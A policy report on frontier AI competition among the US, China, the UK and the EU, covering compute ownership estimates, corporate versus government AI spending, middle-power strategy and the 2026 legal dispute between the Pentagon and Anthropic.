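# Frontier AI competition among the US, China, the UK and the EU, and the risk of strategic irrelevance for middle powers

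## Who competes in frontier AI, and what strategic irrelevance means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract or looking for security holes in software, whereas earlier AI systems each did a single job. A company that trains frontier models is called a frontier lab, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost all frontier labs belong to American or Chinese companies. Some very rich economies, including the United Kingdom and the European Union, therefore buy a technology of growing economic and military importance from companies that answer to foreign governments.

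The AI frontier is hard to define in law because it keeps moving. California's SB 53, a 2025 AI safety act, uses a fixed threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including later fine-tuning. An Nvidia H100, the industry's benchmark chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so 10,000 of them would need about four months of uninterrupted work to reach the threshold. This makes the threshold a decent test of who is competing at all, but it becomes outdated as the leaders use more computing, and a laggard can cross it years after they did.

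### What goes into a frontier model

In pre-training, the first stage of building a model, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the network to reduce its mistakes. Those strengths are the model's weights, and for practical purposes the file of weights is the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward good answers and penalise bad ones, which takes less computing power but a lot of skilled labour. Every use of the finished model also takes computing power, and recent models need a lot of it because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A country that obtained a copy of the weights would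 therefore still need chips and electricity to use them.

Compute usually means those chips and the data centres around them, and it depends on a long supply chain. The chain starts with minerals and energy, followed by the machines that print circuits onto silicon, with their optics, measuring instruments and materials. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply much of this equipment, along with the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it does not make its own chips. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Cloud companies put the chips in data centres and rent them out, labs train models on them, and other businesses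 build products on the models.

A step in this chain that few suppliers can perform is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can stop the rest of the chain. TSMC's factories are the obvious example. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the models themselves are now chokepoints too, because in June 2026 the US government briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models.

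Companies, rather than states, build frontier AI. In the mid-twentieth century, governments paid for nearly all the research behind modern computing, at Bletchley Park and through the Pentagon. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* (about 2024) draws this contrast and concludes that AI costs too much for national governments to fund alone. This is puzzling at first sight, because the *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which many governments could afford.

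But the price keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a cost for leading models that grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At that rate, a budget that pays for a leading model today will cover somewhere between an eighth and a fortieth of the cost of one in three years. Companies can keep up because they sell what they build. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht describes how revenue buys more compute, users generate data that helps win more users, and capable models help build more capable ones. A ministry that trains a model and then shelves it gets none of these benefits. Industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

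### The four competitors

The United States hosts most of the leading labs and most of the computing infrastructure. It produced 59 notable models in 2025 and has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest cloud and data-centre companies) own 71% of the world's AI compute. The federal government owns very little of this infrastructure, but it has jurisdiction over the companies that own it. The country's vulnerabilities include its dependence on Taiwan and an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving there.

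China is the nearest rival, with 35 notable models in 2025 and the lead in research publications and patents. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The gap is much wider on some tasks, though. In July, the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 tasks that involved breaking into software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of them, while the strongest American models, with their safeguards off, averaged twenty. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. Several of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, which matters as much as the scores to countries worried about American restrictions.

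The United Kingdom has AI talent, but Google bought its best-known lab, London-based DeepMind, in 2014 for around $500 million. DeepMind is still headquartered in London, but its parent company in California has the final say over its models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats the sale as the start of a steady flow of British researchers to the United States and out of academia. The UK government does have its own AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and researches safeguards. The institute was one of the two testers of Kimi K3.

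The European Union has a very large market, a record of regulating it, and one well-known model developer, Mistral, in Paris. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, was the first major law to treat general-purpose models as a separate class. Mistral trains and releases such models, but its estimated compute is below California's threshold. Brookings argues that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management," although it also finds that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave.

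### Middle powers and sovereign AI

In frontier AI, a middle power is a state or bloc that has real economic or diplomatic weight but does not lead the field. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of the term, basing it variously on military strength, regional influence or how a country describes itself. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, avoid this dispute by defining AI middle powers by their position. These jurisdictions host no frontier developer, so they cannot regulate the creation of frontier models, but their markets, regional influence or rule-making give them some leverage over how companies deploy the models.

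Under that definition, a wealthy country can still be a middle power. The EU's economy is roughly the size of China's, but the EU is a middle power in AI, as are Japan, South Korea and Canada. British ministers have accepted the label. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

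Such governments usually respond by announcing a plan for sovereign AI. In its useful, strict sense, the phrase means AI models, compute or companies that a state can rely on without another state's permission. In practice, people use it much more loosely. Nvidia applies it to computing projects that foreign governments support, which made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes that companies, not states, appear to own most of these projects. Chatham House uses it for any strategy that lets a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests, and a country could do a fair amount of that on American hardware.

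Japan's Noetra project shows how demanding the strict meaning is. It has investment from 44 companies and organisations and aims to build Japanese models for robots and factories. But Brookings observes that its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. An open-weight model does better on the permission test, since nobody can recall a file already on a Japanese disk, but the chips that run it raise the same problem. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer of the supply chain, and at what cost, rather than whether it "is" sovereign in AI.

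### Strategic irrelevance

A state is strategically irrelevant when it remains legally sovereign, with its own courts and a seat at the United Nations, but others no longer need to consider its choices when they make plans.

Leicht gives the fullest account of how AI could bring this about. He assumes that AI progress continues or speeds up, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that power goes to whoever can deploy the best systems. Under these assumptions, labs and officials in Washington have reasons to serve Americans first, including a shortage of computing capacity and the fear of misuse. Economies with full access grow faster. The others keep exporting goods such as machines and suits, but their earnings are a shrinking share of a growing world economy. They have also lost most of their leverage, and Leicht argues that countries that spent their effort on a second-best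 copy of American AI have built what the AI leaders want least.

Strategic irrelevance is different from poverty. People on Leicht's periphery get richer and healthier every year, but they fall further behind and have no say. A state with a smaller economy can also still be relevant. Taiwan's economy is a fraction of the size of Germany's, yet no government can plan for AI without considering what happens to TSMC.

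Dependence is different again, because it can be mutual. The United States needs Taiwanese factories, European lithography and Korean memory, while the makers of those things need American processors and cloud services. Brookings uses "subordination" for dependence that is no longer mutual. For years Europe relied on the American GPS system, and Washington could deny the service in a crisis. Europe was dependent without being irrelevant, and it eventually paid for its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski offer this as a close parallel with frontier AI. The politics are similar, but the finances are less so, because the price of a satellite constellation does not double every year as frontier AI costs do.

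Tom Reed, interviewing Leicht, questioned how serious the danger is, arguing that the United States already outmatches most countries in most fields and they are doing fine. The answer depends in good part on how much more useful the best models are than the open-weight or cheap ones that anyone can get. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), calls this difference the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, a country that loses access to the best models can switch to the next best with little disruption. Leicht replies that for some uses no fixed level of capability is "good enough", because what a country needs in cyber defence or financial trading depends on what its opponent has.

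That reply is persuasive for those fields but much weaker for hospital scheduling, for example. Even in cyber security, the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still result from basic failings such as unpatched systems. How much a country should give up for access also depends on the size of the premium. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects above all to the suggestion that Europe should give up almost anything for the latest American models.

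### Four questions

In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* (2025), Leicht proposed two tests for a middle power: what it contributes to an economy full of AI, and what strategic leverage it has. More recent concerns are broader. In *Locked in*, the British think tank IPPR warns that critical systems could lose their supply, that the economic gains could flow overseas, and that the UK could be unable to regulate AI on its own terms.

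1. *Access: can others cut the state off?* A model that runs on a foreign company's servers can vanish by administrative order. One that runs at home on downloaded weights cannot, at least until the chips need replacing.
2. *Leverage: can the state make that costly?* It might supply a part nobody else makes, or buy so much that the labs would lobby on its behalf. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* wants Britain's continued access to be in the interest of both Washington and the labs.
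3. *Voice: does it help decide the rules?* Having laws is not enough. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty middle-power jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions sit in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty imposes a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it.
4. *Protection: can it defend itself and run its economy without the best models?* This depends on the frontier premium, and also on dull things like whether hospitals update their software.

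Varnia is a hypothetical country of nine million people. Its banks and ministries rent American models over the internet, while its electricity grid operators use a Chinese open-weight model that they downloaded last year and run on their own machines. One Varnian firm grinds the mirrors for every machine that prints advanced chips. Varnia fails on access because an order from Washington could switch off the rented models overnight. It passes on leverage because chip factories on three continents would stop expanding without its mirrors. It has no voice, since its diplomats learn about new rules from press reports. Its result on protection is mixed, because after a cutoff the electricity would stay on but the banks would face attackers with better tools than their own.

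Varnia is deeply dependent but still matters. Suppose a firm in Arizona then learns to grind the same mirrors that Varnia makes. Nothing changes inside Varnia that year. Wages hold, the grid works, and the ministries keep their subscriptions. But the official in Washington who drafts the next export order no longer has a reason to consider how Varnia would respond.

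## How government budgets compare with private AI spending

Varnia would have less to fear from that official if it could build its own frontier models, but a country of nine million people almost certainly cannot afford to. The United Kingdom and the European Union are far richer and have both put public money into AI, but a handful of American companies spend vastly more.

### What the companies spend

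Most of the money is capital spending, which pays for lasting assets such as data centres and chips. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the companies' plans for 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of at most $740 billion. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's lab xAI, expects to spend up to $88 billion. This brings the maximum to $828 billion, not far below the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence in a year.

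The four largest spenders raised these plans from around $640 billion in January (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*) to $720–740 billion by October. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

The independent labs are smaller, but they are growing faster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. That total excludes a further $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic will pay these sums over many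 years and is betting that its revenue will keep growing fast enough to cover them.

Adding Anthropic's commitments to the capital spending of Amazon and Google would count much of the same infrastructure twice, because Anthropic pays to use data centres that those two companies build.

Stanford HAI's AI Index tracks private investment in AI companies, which in 2025 came to about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the American lead because China also puts a lot of public money into technology through government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds for favoured industries, and a count of private investment leaves much of it out. The count also excludes what large companies in both countries spend on their own data centres. The ratio is hard to square with model performance, since the best Chinese models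 came close to the American ones on general benchmarks in March 2026.

### British and European money in hours and days

In October 2026, the UK government announced an AI package worth over £700 million. The EU plans to put up to €10 billion of public money into gigafactories, its name for very large AI data centres.

To compare them with the four companies' plans, start with the upper figure of $740 billion for 2026. Dividing by 365 gives about $2.03 billion a day, and dividing again by 24 gives about $84 million an hour. For the euro, the conversions in Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, imply a rate of about $1.12, so €10 billion is $11.2 billion. If a pound is worth about $1.30, £700 million is $910 million. (Ten cents either way on the pound changes the result by less than an hour.)

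| Public money | In dollars | Time for the four companies to spend it, at the planned 2026 rate | At the third-quarter rate | At the planned rate, if only half the spending is for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK package, £700 million | $0.91 billion | 10.8 hours | 9.6 hours | 21.5 hours |
| EU gigafactory money, €10 billion | $11.2 billion | 5.5 days | 4.9 days | 11 days |

The British package therefore equals less than half a day of the companies' capital spending, and the European one less than a week.

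The comparison is crude, and some of its flaws make government budgets look larger relative to company spending than they are. Public packages usually run over several years, while the company figures cover one. If the EU spread its €10 billion evenly over five years, each year's share would equal a little over one day of the companies' spending.

Other faults in the comparison make the governments look worse than they are. Some of the $740 billion isn't spent on AI. Amazon's capital spending, for example, also covers warehouses. The last column of the table therefore assumes that half the money goes to other things. The true share is uncertain, but no plausible figure would raise the results from days to months. Public money also attracts private money, but even if every public euro in the gigafactories drew in two private ones, the total would equal only about seventeen days of the companies'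 spending. American companies also build some of their data centres in Europe, so part of the $740 billion pays for European concrete and electrical equipment, although the companies keep control of the machines.

Neither sum includes everything the UK or the EU spends on AI. Counting university grants and public supercomputers would narrow the gap with private spending somewhat, but it would take a great many grants to equal one week of that spending.

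### Who owns the world's compute

The spending matters because it buys computing power. The five American hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while total compute grew.

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so that figure is an estimate by Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Owners* explains the method. The researchers first infer how many chips each major designer has sold from financial results, analysts' estimates and press reports. They then divide those chips among buyers, using company disclosures and reports of large purchases. Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, they convert the totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The conversion uses each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is imprecise but fast and suits AI. Google's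 TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The researchers run the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and report the median result.

A chip's top speed is an imperfect guide to its usefulness. Chips that run AI agents spend much of their time moving data between memory and processors, and newer chips have improved faster at that than at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The estimates also count chips when the designer records the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on. These limitations would not overturn a figure as lopsided as 71%, but they are a reason to give little weight to small differences between owners.

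Ownership figures also don't show who uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs and the estimate assigns rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute the labs themselves had available at the end of 2025, and describes its numbers as more tentative than the ownership data. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together the three used perhaps 20% to 30% of the compute then in operation. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab may have used another 15%, about half of what their parent companies owned.

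The five best-equipped frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran Instagram's recommendations, smaller companies' models, image generators, scientific software and the like. This is mildly encouraging for middle powers, because any one frontier lab uses much less hardware than the hyperscalers' totals suggest. OpenAI, for example, used roughly a tenth of the global supply.

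That encouragement is short-lived because the totals are growing so fast. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

A country's share of compute does not by itself show how much power its government has over that compute. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between activities that belong to companies headquartered in a country and activities that take place on its soil. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions in the AI supply chain that the report records, but only one of those involves production in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither connection alone gives a government control. An American-owned data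 centre in Britain counts as American compute if classified by ownership and British compute if classified by location, but the British government may have little say over it in either case.

### Why China's share appears as 15%, 10% or 5%

This difference between location and ownership explains much of the confusion about China's share of world AI compute. Three figures are in circulation, all derived from Epoch AI's data.

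The figure of about 15% dates from 2025 and compares known AI clusters (large groups of linked chips) by location. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data up to July 2025, cautions that the Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and are lower bounds, since China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. Researchers miss a lot of American compute too. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the sixty or so giant data centres in a newer Epoch AI list were equivalent to only about 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide in July 2026. A country's share of known clusters may therefore be quite different from its share of all compute.

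Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Their share had been falling. The estimate groups chips by the buyer's nationality, wherever the chips are located, and excludes those smuggled into China in breach of American export controls.

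The newest estimate of China's share, about 10%, comes from customs records and data on domestic production. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, which turns finished silicon into a usable component, so trade records show a good deal about where they go next. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports from the same research that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The article adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

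Smuggling could explain much of the gap between the 5% and 10% figures for China's share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Companies worldwide had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and 5% of that is 1 million. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to between 8% and 9%, or to about 13% at the top of the range. Customs data can reveal some of this smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

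The 10% figure is the best of the three for the location of compute in late 2026, but none of them includes foreign compute that Chinese companies rent. American rules generally allow such rentals, as Epoch AI notes, so a Chinese lab could train a model in a Malaysian data centre without adding to China's share. The most useful number for judging what Chinese labs can build would be all the compute they can use, but there is no good public estimate of that.

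### Can states not compete, or do they choose not to?

Governments can compete with the companies in total resources, though many people conclude otherwise from sums like these. The British state spends more than £1.2 trillion a year, and the governments of the EU's member states together spend more than €8 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion. The British state spends more than twenty times that amount, and the EU's governments spend more than a hundred times. Most of this money already goes to commitments such as pensions, hospitals, schools and interest on debt, but it is still a choice for a government to spend £700 million on AI and hundreds of times as much on other things.

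The strength of that argument depends on whether a state wants to match one company or all four. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is about £38 billion, or 3% of British public spending, and about €45 billion, or just over 0.5% of what Europe's governments spend. Proposing such spending would be politically difficult for a British chancellor, but countries have found similar sums for wars and pandemics. Matching the four companies' combined $740 billion would take nearly half of British public spending, or about 8% of the total for Europe's governments.

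Britain and the EU spend less on AI than a single lab largely because they have other priorities. Britain could not afford to match the whole American build-out, and Europe could do so only if its countries acted together, which they rarely do. The EU's 27 national governments control most European public money. The EU's own budget is less than €200 billion a year, so spending $50 billion on compute would take more than a fifth of it.

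Delay makes the choice more expensive. Brockman's $50 billion was triple what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, so matching the company a year earlier would have cost Britain about £13 billion. The state would also have to keep paying. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, a national cluster with 1% of the world's compute today would have 0.3% in a year and less than 0.1% in two. Growth has slowed a little from its early pace. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even at that pace, the cluster's share would shrink quickly without further purchases.

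A government that did find the money would have trouble spending it well. Britain's first obstacle is debt, on which it already pays more than £100 billion a year in interest. Procurement rules are another obstacle. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed large expansions of its deals with Amazon and Google and added a third cloud supplier. A European ministry would normally have to hold an open competition for contracts of that size, and the losers could challenge the result in court. These rules exist mainly to prevent corruption and waste, and suspending them for AI would probably lead to some of each.

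Governments also struggle to match what private companies pay AI researchers. When Meta wanted to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Civil-service pay scales don't allow such offers. A state could set up a company outside those scales, but ministers would then have to defend salaries many times their own.

Chips are scarce as well. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and buyers who need capacity at short notice pay the most. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of a second site. At that price, the EU's whole €10 billion would cover about nine months' rent. Building data centres would be cheaper over time but slower, partly because they need so much electricity. OpenAI's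 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 equalled roughly a twentieth of the UK's average electricity demand, and a new grid connection for even a fraction of that can take years. Companies face the same shortages of chips and power, but the largest placed their orders long ago.

### How revenue pays for the next round

Governments would find it hardest to copy the cycle Leicht describes, in which sales of one model pay for the compute behind the next. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, mostly on demand for models that write software and carry out long tasks. Sales like that persuade investors to put in more, and by the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about thirteen times the EU's gigafactory funding. This money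 lets it sign multi-year compute contracts, which cost much less per chip than short-term deals.

Hyperscalers rent chips to AI labs and use AI to sell more advertising, so their data centres can make money even if their own chatbots do poorly. A government data centre that hosts a national model has no advertising business to help cover its costs.

China's experience suggests that public support doesn't easily replace revenue from customers. According to Epoch AI, its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, despite a huge home market and government backing.

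The cycle of private AI investment could still break. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% over the summer, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. It made an operating loss of $567 million, partly because of expensive short-term compute, after a profit the quarter before. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations generated in cash. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large American technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about this spending. If investors stop supporting it, private spending will fall and the gap with government budgets will narrow. A government with money available might then be able to buy chips cheaply, but its tax revenue from the stock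 market would be falling at the same time.

Governments could also make up for some of the missing customers by buying from a national lab. Public hospitals, tax offices and the military buy a great deal of software, and guaranteed contracts from all of them would give the lab its first steady income. But their staff would have to use a weaker model for the years it took the lab to catch up, so tax officials, for example, would have a worse model than the accountants they deal with.

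## The United States: a government that depends on companies it does not own

The American government doesn't have a frontier model either. It could afford to build one, since it spends about $7 trillion a year, more than nine times what the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. But no federal agency is known to have built one, and the government's soldiers, spies and civil servants use models from private labs.

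### What the federal government owns

Most of the government's best computers belong to the Department of Energy, which oversees 17 national laboratories. One of these laboratories, Lawrence Livermore in California, houses El Capitan, which led the main ranking of the world's supercomputers throughout 2025. Its roughly 44,500 AMD chips are equivalent to about as many H100s. OpenAI had nearly forty times that much computing power at the end of 2025. The comparison is slightly unfair because El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, which requires much more precise arithmetic than AI does, but it shows roughly how far the government is from training a frontier model on its own machines.

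In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to connect the laboratories' computers and scientific data with AI models. Its stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The following month the department announced a little over $320 million for it, an amount the four companies spend in under four hours. The department's Office of Science also receives a little over $8 billion a year, about two weeks of Amazon's capital spending, but that money has to cover particle accelerators, fusion experiments and salaries.

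The mission relies on companies for both models and machines. In December 2025, 24 organisations signed agreements to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The largest computer the department announced that year, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is a joint project with Nvidia and Oracle. It is planned to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s, which is less computing power than one data centre that Anthropic rents from xAI. In a similar $1 billion partnership with AMD, the department provides the site, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing time.

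### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that gets its AI from suppliers has to accept their conditions or persuade the suppliers to change them. In early 2026, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic change its conditions.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for government use were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

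That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Pentagon objected to a supplier restricting the military more than the law does.

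On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defence), met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence work. Or he might compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

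Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation came only on 3 March, supported by a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Two days after writing it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

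### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which sent Anthropic to two different courts.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
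| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found little evidence of any danger. The government had first suggested that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. By August, neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They argued instead that the government could not trust Anthropic, but Lin concluded that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing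 beforehand. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court considered a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's account of the opinion, explains that Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague did not think the law required a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is a supply-chain risk, even if its reasons are good.

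Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one in training. The majority also disagreed with Lin about free speech, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

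Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and thought Congress had meant hostile and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

CCIA, a technology industry group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so its alarm at the ruling is unsurprising. But Henderson's warning does follow from the majority's definitions, because almost any software supplier enforces some restrictions on use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes the opposing case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping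 control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the system will do.

That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, but a weaker one for labeling a company a national security risk. Anthropic's lawyer made much the same point at the May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly and feared that Anthropic would add new "red lines".

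On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. Meanwhile, the 2018 law keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. When the courts first split in the spring, MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and that civilian agencies could keep buying it.

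### The 30-day review

While its lawyers defended the designation, the government was also seeking access to Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos in April but held it back from general release because it was so good at finding security holes in critical systems. The company briefed senior officials and later gave government partners access. According to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began using it.

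Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that concern about Mythos prompted an executive order on 2 June. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the partners may get access well before the public launch.

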